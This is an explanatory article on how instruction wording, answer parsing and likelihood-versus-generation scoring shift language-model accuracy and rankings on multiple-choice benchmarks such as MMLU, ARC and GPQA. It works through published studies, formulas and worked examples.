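# How instruction wording changes language-model rankings on multiple-choice benchmarks

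## What a multiple-choice score is made of

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions, each with a known correct option, that researchers use to compare models. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right, and a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy.

A multiple-choice benchmark supplies the questions, the options and the answer key. Whoever runs the benchmark still has to write the instruction that tells the model how to reply, and decide how to map the model's output to one of the options. Research groups make these choices differently, and a model's accuracy can change with them even when the questions stay the same.

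Much of the research on the problem uses MMLU, ARC or GPQA. MMLU (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 14,079 of them form the test set. ARC (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018, *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*) is older and easier for people. It has 7,787 science questions from school tests, nearly all with four options. Its "Challenge" set contains the questions that two simple programs both got wrong. GPQA is by far the hardest of the three, with 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access got 34% of them right after more than half an hour on each,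 and experts in the field got 65%. Many evaluators use only GPQA's "Diamond" subset, 198 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

The arithmetic is simple. For a benchmark of N questions, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write accuracy as

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$$

where $a_i$ is the correct option for question $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ is the option that the evaluator credits to the model, and the bracket counts 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ. On GPQA Diamond a single question is worth half a percentage point. Even the averaging leaves some room: Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, point out that averaging MMLU over its 57 subjects, instead of over its questions, moves the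 result by several points. But most of the difficulty sits in $\hat{c}_i$, because a model outputs probabilities or text, and somebody has to turn these into an option.

### The parts of a prompt

The prompt is everything the model receives. Here is one easy question with three different instructions. The labels in capitals on the right are not part of the prompt.

```
Which gas makes up most of the air?          QUESTION
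A. Oxygen                                    OPTIONS
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
Answer:                                      CLOSING CUE
```

```
Reply with the letter only.                  INSTRUCTION
Which gas makes up most of the air?          QUESTION
A. Oxygen                                    OPTIONS
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
Answer:                                      CLOSING CUE
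```

```
Think step by step, then give the letter.    INSTRUCTION
Which gas makes up most of the air?          QUESTION
A. Oxygen                                    OPTIONS
B. Nitrogen
C. Carbon dioxide
D. Argon
```

The first prompt contains no explicit instruction. It relies only on the closing cue, which ends the text where an option letter is the natural continuation. The second adds a format constraint, an instruction that prescribes the form of the reply. The third asks for reasoning first and omits the closing cue, because ending with "Answer:" would encourage the model to give the letter before the reasoning.

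Real prompts often contain more text. The original MMLU prompt opens with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by the name of the subject and up to five solved examples, and it ends with "Answer:". Prompts for chat models may also include a system prompt, which is standing text placed before the user's message. The prompt template is the whole fixed pattern, including spacing and labels. The harness is the software that fills the template, runs the model and scores the result. Biderman and colleagues maintain a widely used one, the LM Evaluation Harness.

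### Scoring the options by likelihood

One way to get an answer is to let the model write nothing at all. In likelihood scoring, the evaluator reads off the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers and takes the highest. Hendrycks and colleagues did this with the option letters:

$$\hat{c} = \underset{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}}{\arg\max}\; P(\ell \mid \text{instruction},\, \text{question},\, \text{options},\, \text{cue})$$

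The model's answer is whichever of the four letters has the highest probability of coming next, given the whole prompt. The question and options come from the benchmark. The instruction and cue come from whoever runs the test, which is how wording can affect a likelihood score.

Suppose that after the first prompt a model gives "A" a probability of 0.18, "B" 0.41, "C" 0.09 and "D" 0.04. B is the most probable letter and the correct answer, so the model scores a point. The four probabilities add up to 0.72. The other 0.28 is spread over continuations such as "The" or "Nitrogen", which letter scoring doesn't count. The method would work the same way if the four letters had a total probability of only 0.02. Letter scoring therefore yields an answer even from a model that would have begun with something other than a letter if left to write freely.

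The evaluator can also score the text of the options instead of their letters. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. Hybrid scoring keeps the prompt unchanged, including the four options, and compares the probabilities of "Oxygen", "Nitrogen", "Carbon dioxide" and "Argon" as continuations. Cloze scoring removes the options from the prompt, leaving only the question and the cue, and compares the same four continuations. The order and labels of the options therefore can't influence the model under cloze scoring, but the task is no longer multiple choice.

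Option texts differ in length, which letters do not. Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an option of $m$ tokens. Each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, so raw likelihoods favour short options. The usual fix is to divide the sum by the option's length in tokens or bytes. Dividing by tokens ranks options by the geometric mean of their token probabilities.

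The invented figures below show the example under each variant, assuming that "Carbon dioxide" is two tokens and each of the other names is one. In the cloze case, "Carbon" has a probability of 0.12, and "dioxide" has a probability of 0.90 after "Carbon".

| What the evaluator scores | Oxygen | Nitrogen | Carbon dioxide | Argon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, options shown | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.04 | B |
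| Text, options shown (hybrid) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | B |
| Text, options hidden (cloze) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.01 | B |
| Text, options hidden, per token | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.01 | C |

In the last row, the correction for length turns a right answer into a wrong one. "Dioxide" is nearly certain after "Carbon", which raises the average for carbon dioxide. If the correct option had been long, the same correction could just as easily have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

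None of these variants is the official one for every benchmark. MMLU was released with letter scoring. ARC was released before researchers routinely tested models by prompting them, and they later adapted it for prompting in cloze form. On ARC's Challenge set, Biderman and colleagues measured Mixtral-8x7B at 56.7% under cloze scoring and 81.3% when they showed the options and scored the letters. The older GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is about what guessing would give. These gaps come from the scoring method and the prompt layout together, so they don't show the effect of rewording the instruction alone.

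### Reading the answer from generated text

The alternative, generate-and-parse scoring, is to let the model write a reply and then use a parser to find the answer in it. Many parsers are regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. Others are language models trained to pick out the chosen option.

After "Reply with the letter only", the model in the example might write "B". The parser returns B, and the answer counts as correct. After "Think step by step, then give the letter", the model might write that air is about 78 percent nitrogen and 21 percent oxygen, so the answer is B. The parser then has to skip the reasoning and find the letter at the end. The model might also reply "Nitrogen", which a human marker would accept, but a parser that searches only for letters finds nothing. Most harnesses count this parse failure as a wrong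 answer. For this reason, some evaluators use more than one parsing rule. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies both a strict and a flexible parser to models' long replies to ARC questions when they reason first.

The two kinds of scoring agree when the evaluator always takes the most probable next token and that token is a bare option letter. In the figures above, "B" is the most probable next token at 0.41, so the reply begins with "B". If "The" had a probability of 0.50 instead, the reply would begin with a sentence, which might give a different answer from the one letter scoring would choose.

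Biderman and colleagues recommend using likelihoods to score small models and models not trained to follow instructions, because these may give the right answer the highest likelihood but fail to write it in a usable form. Scoring generated text is closer to how people use a chatbot, but the score then depends on both whether the model could identify the right answer and whether it wrote that answer where the parser would find it.

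### Why likelihoods are often out of reach

Letter scoring needs a position in the text where the next token is the answer. A model that reasons first offers no such position. The letter arrives after fifty words in one reply and after five thousand in another, and its probability depends on the reasoning that the model has just produced. If $r$ stands for a possible piece of reasoning, the model's overall probability of answering B is

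$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(B \mid x, r)$$

and the sum runs over every text the model might write on the way. Nobody can compute that. An evaluator can read the probability of "B" at the end of one particular chain of reasoning, but once the chain has settled on nitrogen, the figure will tend to be close to 1 and says little about how the next chain would have gone. Molfese and colleagues accordingly treat likelihood scoring as inapplicable when a model writes freely before it answers.

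Access is the other obstacle. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all of its probabilities, but users of a commercial model see only those the company's interface returns, and in 2026 it often returns none. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove every request for log-probabilities (the logarithms of these probabilities) unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have it, so the restriction does not rule out likelihood scoring for them, though the score would describe the model without its reasoning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that even with reasoning off, a request for log-probabilities failed on GPT-5.4-mini, though it worked on GPT-5.4.

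Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call its Claude models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the log-probability field as ignored. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, warns that the layer silently drops most unsupported fields, so a harness that requests probabilities may get neither the numbers nor an error message.

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, but users report that some newer models don't return them. One developer, in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, had been using them with previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the API began rejecting the request as unsupported. Another, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got none from Gemini 3.1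 Pro or 3.6 Flash, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

An interface that returns probabilities may still return too few. Google's feature returned them only for the token the model chose and its top alternatives. That is enough for letter scoring if all four letters are among them, but not for hybrid or cloze scoring, which need the probability of a complete text that the model never wrote.

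For most leading commercial models this leaves generated text, and the companies have also restricted control over its temperature, the setting that determines how random the output is. Evaluators used to set it to zero to get nearly the same reply each time. OpenAI's guide now tells users to remove the parameter whenever reasoning is on, and according to Anthropic's table, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any value below 1. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs.

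A single results table can mix scoring methods when some models' probabilities are unavailable. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,500 university mathematics questions. It scored the five open models by length-corrected likelihood and the three commercial models by generated text, because probabilities could not be obtained for the commercial ones. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, reached 89.4%, and GPT-5 reached 90.6%. GPT-5 had to put a number inside a prescribed tag, under an instruction that declared any text outside the tag invalid, and it could lose points for bad formatting, which Qwen3-Coder could not. The 1.2-point gap therefore reflects differences in both model and scoring procedure, and the table gives no way to separate them.

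### Comparing two rankings

When the evaluation conditions change and two models trade places, that is a rank reversal. To say how far a whole ranking has changed, researchers mostly use Kendall's tau, which depends on the number of pairs of models that keep their order. Take four imaginary models and two instructions:

| Model | Accuracy, instruction 1 | Accuracy, instruction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 74% | 73% |
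| X | 71% | 68% |
| Y | 70% | 72% |
| Z | 62% | 63% |

Four models make six pairs. Five of them keep their order, and one, X and Y, reverses. Tau is the number of pairs that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Identical rankings give a tau of 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. If W had dropped from first place to last while the other three models kept their order, three of the six pairs would have reversed and tau would be 0. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect tau, so two models swapping places lowers it by the same amount whether the gap is a tenth of a point or ten points.

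Some papers report a rescaled value, $(\tau + 1)/2$, which runs from 0 to 1 and, when there are no ties, is the share of pairs that kept their order. In the example it is 0.83. The two scales are easy to confuse, and 0.5 means fair agreement for plain tau but no agreement for the rescaled value. Alzahrani and colleagues state that they report the rescaled value, but judging by their printed accuracies, they appear to report plain tau. In one of their option-order experiments, they moved every correct answer to position A, and 15 of the 55 pairs among their 11 models reversed. They print 0.455, which is the plain tau for those counts, while the rescaled value would be 0.727.

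## Wording when options are scored by likelihood

Under letter scoring, a new instruction can affect the score only by changing the probabilities of the four letters. Almost any change of wording does this, but the answer is more likely to change if the top two letters had similar probabilities.

A model first computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_\ell(x)$ is the logit of letter $\ell$ after prompt $x$, then

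$$P(\ell \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_\ell(x)}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v(x)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the same for every letter, so it drops out when one letter is compared with another. Suppose that B leads A under the old wording. The size of the lead is

$$m = \log P(B \mid x) - \log P(A \mid x) = z_B(x) - z_A(x)$$

A new wording shifts the two log-probabilities by $\delta_B$ and $\delta_A$, and the lead becomes $m + \delta_B - \delta_A$. A overtakes B if

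$$\delta_A - \delta_B > m$$

A change in wording changes the model's answer only if it shifts the options' probabilities unequally. In the nitrogen example, "B" had a probability of 0.41 and "A" had 0.18. Adding "Reply with the letter only" might raise the total for the four letters from 0.72 to 0.98 without changing their proportions. "B" would then have 0.56 and "A" 0.25, and the answer would still be B. For A to win, the new wording would have to raise A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 2.3. On a harder question, where B has 0.30 and A has 0.28, a factor of 1.08 is enough.

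Rewording an instruction can change many of a model's answers but barely change its accuracy. An answer that changes from right to wrong offsets one that changes from wrong to right, and a change from one wrong option to another doesn't affect accuracy.

### How far the probabilities move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, analysed how much the probability of a single token can change between two prompts with the same meaning. Each layer of a language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and passes it on to the next layer. Two wordings produce two hidden states, $h_0$ and $h_1$. If these lie close together, the change in the log-probability of a token $y$ is roughly

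$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability and the gradient $\nabla_h$ records how steeply the log-probability changes with each number in the hidden state. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then puts a cap on the size of the change:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y \mid h)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

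Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 small models of up to four billion parameters. They used 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC's Challenge set. In Llama3.2-3B on ARC, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the cap from rising. By contrast, an image classifier they examined moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models spread apart prompts that mean the same thing, so nothing keeps the outputs the same.

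The shifts that Liu and Chu measured directly are better evidence than the cap, because a high cap doesn't mean that the shift is large, and the linear approximation is doubtful for hidden states that lie far apart. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, the log-probability of the correct letter differed by 2.49 on average between two prompts with the same meaning, which is a factor of about 12 in probability. When they overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's, the average difference fell to 1.66 if they did so a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters. Some fall was to be expected, because the procedure copies part of one computation into the other.

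Liu and Chu considered one token at a time and found that the log-probability of a wrong letter shifted by about as much as that of the right one. A factor of 12 would change many answers if only one letter shifted. Shifts of equal size, however, could mean that all the letters rise and fall together, which changes no answers, or that one rises while another falls, which changes many. A good deal of the movement is probably shared, because some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:" while others stop after the last option, where any letter is a less natural continuation. The templates also differ in their line breaks, so even the part of the shift that can change answers isn't due to wording alone.

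The same caution applies to another result. In all but two of the models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the logit than the question did. This need not undermine a test of knowledge, because a template that raised the logit of every letter equally on every question would produce the same result without changing the ranking of the options.

They did link the cap to changed answers in one analysis, using an existing measure called PromptSensiScore. For each question, this is the share of template pairs in which the model is right under one template and wrong under the other. A question that a model gets right under 9 of 12 templates scores 27/66, or 0.41. Within each model family, models with a higher cap also had a higher PromptSensiScore, though each family had only two or three models.

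Liu and Chu also compared how far different kinds of edit moved the hidden state. Typing errors usually moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and replacing words with synonyms moved it least. They explain that a misspelled word breaks into different tokens, while a paraphrase keeps most of the tokens in place. If so, careful rewording is one of the milder changes to a prompt.

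### What two small edits did to a ranking

The best early study of how evaluation details affect model rankings is from Alzahrani and colleagues in 2024. They tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and phi families on more than 22 variants of MMLU, and repeated some of the changes on ARC's Challenge set. The changes covered the order of the options, the symbols that label them, the scoring method and the solved examples. Two changes affected only the wording. One removed the subject's name from the opening line, and the other ended the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:".

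The table compares six of the variants with the standard letter-scored test, all without solved examples. The numbers of reversed pairs are calculated from the accuracies that Alzahrani and colleagues report, and tau is on the plain scale.

| Change to the test | Largest change in a model's accuracy, in points | Pairs reversed, of 55 | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every correct answer moved to B | +23.0 (Llama2-7b-chat) | 13 | 0.53 |
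| Letters replaced by rare symbols | −24.6 (phi-2) | 10 | 0.64 |
| Cloze scoring | −24.1 (Yi-34b) | 13 | 0.53 |
| Hybrid scoring | −16.6 (Mistral-7b) | 8 | 0.71 |
| Subject name removed | −0.6 (Llama2-70b) | 1 | 0.96 |
| "Correct Answer:" for "Answer:" | +1.4 (Llama2-13b) | 2 | 0.93 |

Alzahrani and colleagues give the largest move as eight places, by Llama2-7b-chat, which rose from tenth to second when every correct answer was at B. But their own figures show that Llama2-7b moved further, from last place to first, when every correct answer was at A. Nobody would run a real test that way, since it rewards a model for favoring a particular letter, but it shows how strongly these models favored certain letters. Changes that an evaluator might plausibly make also affected the rankings. Yi-6b fell from third to seventh with the rare symbols and to eighth under cloze scoring.

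The two wording changes barely changed the ranking by comparison. Removing the subject name gave a rescaled tau of 0.98 and swapped only Yi-6b and Llama2-70b-chat, which had been 0.01 points apart. Using "Correct Answer:" gave 0.96. It swapped the same two models, as well as Llama2-13b and its chat version, which had been a point apart. When the prompt included five solved examples, neither edit reversed any pair.

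Individual answers were less stable than these scores. Alzahrani and colleagues also grouped questions by correct answer (A, B, C or D) and measured the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the four groups. For Llama2-7b, this was 8.5 points with the standard prompt, 4.5 without the subject name and 15.1 with "Correct Answer:", while overall accuracy was 41.8%, 41.8% and 41.4%. Both edits must have changed a good number of the model's answers, but gains on some letters offset losses on others.

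This is evidence that wording alone does not greatly change rankings when options are scored by likelihood. However, it covers only two small edits, and neither tells the model to answer differently, as a format constraint or a request for reasoning would. The 11 models are also several generations old.

A more recent experiment had a similar result. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) began the instruction with a sentence such as "You are a human" or "You are a migrant" and asked 1,800 MMLU questions, 100 from each of 18 subjects. They scored Llama 3.1 8B both by the likelihoods of the letters and by its generated answers. When the sentence changed, accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points under likelihood scoring and 2.0 under generation. In a subject with 100 questions, 1.3 points is little more than one question.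 Some of the extra variation under generation may have been chance, because they sampled the replies at a temperature of 0.1 instead of zero.

### One benchmark, three implementations

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 49% on MMLU there but about 64% in Meta's paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, an investigation by the leaderboard's operator, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, attributed the difference to separate implementations of the test. Meta had adapted the original MMLU code, while the leaderboard ran the LM Evaluation Harness. Hugging Face ran several models through both implementations and a third from Stanford's HELM suite. All three put five solved examples before the question.

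| | Original | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line with the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Question:" before the question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Choices:" before the options | No | No | Yes |
| What earns the point | Right letter is the likeliest of the four | Model generates the right letter | Right letter plus its option text is the likeliest of the four |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
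| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The original code and HELM use nearly the same wording but score differently. Only HELM penalises a model whose most probable next token is something other than a letter, such as "Zygote". Their scores for each model differ by at most 2.4 points, and both put the five best models in the same order. This is probably because the prompt includes five solved questions that each end in a letter, which usually makes a letter the most probable next token.

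The Harness differed from the original in both wording and scoring, and Falcon-40B overtook LLaMA-65B on it. This comparison alone doesn't show how much each difference mattered. HELM also wrote "Question:" before the question, with little effect, and when Alzahrani and colleagues removed the subject name from five-example prompts, no model's score changed by more than half a point. This leaves the word "Choices:" and the scoring of whole option texts to explain most of LLaMA-65B's 15-point drop, and the scoring is much more likely to be the cause.

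The Harness's developers then rewrote their MMLU test to match the original, and Hugging Face recalculated the leaderboard. It has since archived the leaderboard, after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

### Reading the letter in the wrong place

The 2023 models mostly continued plain text. A chat model takes its input in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's reply begins. The first token of that reply may not be an answer letter, as it usually is after "Answer:" in plain text.

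Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested four combinations of template, solved examples and scoring method on the same Qwen3-14B weights, using 1,000 MMLU questions. When the model wrote its answer inside the chat template and a parser extracted it, the score was 77.2% without solved examples and 75.2% with five. Scoring by letter probabilities on a plain prompt with five examples gave 75.8%. These three scores are within two points of each other despite the different setups. The fourth setup kept the chat template but read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, and the score fell to 21.1%.

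Guessing at random would give 25%. Always choosing A would give about 23% on the full MMLU test, where A is the least common correct answer. So at that position the letter probabilities held almost no information about the question. The same weights scored 77.2% when the model could write its answer, so the model still had the knowledge.

The size of the failure varied greatly by model. Verma compared generated answers with letter scoring behind a chat template on two other models as well:

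| Model | Points lost by reading the first position |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6 |

Verma did not isolate the cause of these differences. Possible causes include where each template leads the model to place its answer, how each model splits letters into tokens, and how each model was trained after pretraining. An evaluator who ran all three models through this setup would rank Qwen3-14B far too low and would see no sign of the mistake in the output, because letter scoring always returns a letter.

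Biderman and colleagues had found a milder form of this dependence on the model. Switching MMLU from a hybrid prompt style to the original letter style raised Mistral-7B from 48.3% to 58.6% but lowered Falcon-7B from 29.1% to 25.4%, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one style to the other.

### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A chat model may start its reply with "Sure", or it may decline to answer. In either case the letters share whatever probability is left over at the first position, and the likeliest of them need not be the one the model goes on to choose. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the two differ. They took six chat models, recorded the letter with the highest first-token probability, let each model write its full reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it had chosen. On MMLU, with an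 instruction to "only give a single letter", they got these results:

| Model | Questions where the two answers differ | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

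Llama 2 7B's written answer differed from its first-token answer on half the questions, but its two accuracies are only six points apart because, as with flips caused by wording, many of the disagreements cancel out or are between two wrong options. The six models rank in the same order in both columns, though the gaps between them differ. Mistral 7B v0.1 leads Llama 2 13B by 4.4 points on written answers and by 11 on first tokens, so a third model with a score between theirs could easily have changed places with one of them.

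Llama 2 7B refused to answer any of the questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, which makes up 6% of the test. Scoring by the likelihood of each answer letter would still have credited it with some correct answers there.

Wang and colleagues varied the instruction on 414 opinion questions from public surveys. The loosest version asked the model to select one of the options, and the strictest told it to start the answer with a single letter. In five of the six models, the stricter instruction brought the first token and the written answer closer together. Adding an example of the format did the opposite in most models. The example was a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C". With it in the prompt, Llama 2 70B's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strict instruction. The researchers had shuffled the options ten times for every question, so the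 content of the options can't explain the preference. The written answers were spread much more evenly. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both kinds of answer moved towards A and B.

A few words in the instruction caused this unequal shift, which is the kind that flips answers. Survey questions have no correct option, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy. Opinions may also be easier to sway than answers to factual questions, because a model is less likely to strongly favour one option to begin with.

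Wang and colleagues found written answers more consistent than first-token choices when the order of the options changed, in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, again found written answers more robust, except in Mistral, where the two answers mostly matched. Sorokovikova and colleagues found what looks like the reverse, but they kept the order of the options fixed, changed one sentence of the instruction, and used a newer model under a strict demand for a single letter. Refusals may also have made the written answers in the survey experiment look more consistent, since a model that declines a question under every order counts as consistent.

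### Likelihood without a question

In all these experiments the model sees a question and a set of options, so its letter probabilities depend partly on how well it understands the task. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) removed the task. A language model first rewrote every option as a statement, so the question about air would become "Nitrogen makes up most of the air", "Oxygen makes up most of the air" and so on. The model under test then processed each statement separately, without any instruction or the other options. Its answer was the statement with the lowest perplexity, meaning the highest likelihood after the correction for length in tokens. The paper compared this method with ordinary prompting, in which the model had to write only the letter, across 95 models of 0.1 to 104 billion parameters and about 89,000 questions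 from ten datasets.

Accuracy at ranking statements rose slowly with model size, and instruction tuning made little difference. Accuracy under prompting rose steeply with size. Many small models did worse when prompted than when ranking statements, while large models did far better. Instruction-tuned models began to do better under prompting at a smaller size than models without that training. Bondielli and colleagues take this to mean that much of the improvement under prompting comes from getting better at selecting an answer on request, and less from a stronger tendency to rate true statements as more likely.

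The finding in their title is not about letter scoring. In a separate check on 51 models, they scored each option by likelihood, with the question and all the options in the prompt. These scores rose with model size at about the same rate as scores from prompted answers, with no significant difference in slope. But the two sets of scores were only moderately correlated across models (0.54), so models could still rank differently under the two methods.

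Scoring statements by perplexity removes the instruction, but the evaluator still has to choose how to word the statements. For most models, the best and second-best statements had almost the same perplexity, so a slight rephrasing could change which one ranked first. Bondielli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to phrasing, and they tried to limit the problem by giving all the statements for a question the same sentence structure.

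## What the instruction does to a generated answer

When a model writes a reply, the instruction can change the score in two ways. It can change how the model works out the answer, and it can change the form in which the answer appears. Take this question:

```
A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount.
What did it cost before the discount?
A. $96
B. $100
C. $104
D. $120
```

The correct answer is B, because 80 is 80% of 100. Here are two instructions, each with an invented reply:

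| Instruction | Reply | Model's answer | Letter the parser finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply with the letter only. | A | $96, wrong | A |
| Explain how you get the answer. | The sale price is 80% of the original, and 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100, so the coat cost $100. | $100, right | None |

Both replies score zero. The first makes the obvious mistake of adding 20% to the sale price, and the second gets the sum right but never names a letter. A model does limited computation for each token, so a one-letter reply leaves little room for working. Written steps become part of the text that the model reads before it writes the next token, so it can use them to work out the answer.

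Let $a$ be the share of replies that contain the right answer, and $r$ the share of those that the parser reads correctly. If the parser never credits a wrong reply by mistake, the score is

$$S = a \cdot r$$

A format constraint mostly raises $r$. A request for reasoning tends to raise $a$, but it often lowers $r$. Suppose a model has $a = 0.70$ and $r = 0.99$ under a format constraint, but $a = 0.76$ and $r = 0.90$ when it reasons first. Its score falls from 69.3% to 68.4% with reasoning, although it gets six more questions right in every hundred.

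### Eight small models under four instructions

Molfese and colleagues measured both effects in 2025. They tested eight chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ARC's Challenge set, on OpenBookQA (questions that combine a science fact with common sense) and on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had rechecked. The models always wrote the most probable next token and had to stop after 512 tokens. There were four prompt settings:

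- **Free:** the prompt asks for the correct answer and leaves the form open.
- **Constrained:** the prompt adds "Answer exactly as 'Answer: [label]'".
- **Step by step:** the prompt asks for the reasoning first, and then for an answer in that same form.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt includes five solved examples and no explicit rule about form.

To check the automatic scoring, four annotators read 1,000 replies to MMLU-Redux questions, 250 from each setting, and recorded which option each reply had chosen. They didn't know the correct answers or which model had written the reply. Molfese and colleagues then compared the annotators' readings with the automatic ones, using Cohen's kappa:

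$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two readings agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The table shows kappa times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Free | Step by step | Constrained | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
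| Letter likelihoods | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8B | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5B | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Annotators with each other | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

xFinder is a pair of language models trained to extract answers. These figures are not percentages of replies. If the four letters are about equally common, a kappa of 84.3 means that the regular expressions agreed with the annotators on about 88% of the step-by-step replies, and 97.9 means about 98% of the constrained ones.

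Asking for reasoning made the answers harder to read and also produced more replies without one. The annotators found no valid choice in 29 of the 250 step-by-step replies, compared with 16 free, 8 few-shot and 5 constrained replies. Of those 29, 11 contradicted themselves and 10 reached the 512-token limit.

This table shows how reasoning affected accuracy on MMLU-Redux by comparing the constrained and step-by-step prompts, first with regular expressions as the parser and then with xFinder. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

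| Model | Constrained, regular expressions | Step by step, regular expressions | Constrained, xFinder | Step by step, xFinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 75.2% | 72.1% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 67.8% | 70.1% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.4% | 70.2% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 57.4% | 53.0% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 44.5% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 46.7% |
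| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 44.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.1% | 37.7% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Average | 57.7% | 57.6% | 57.9% | 60.3% |

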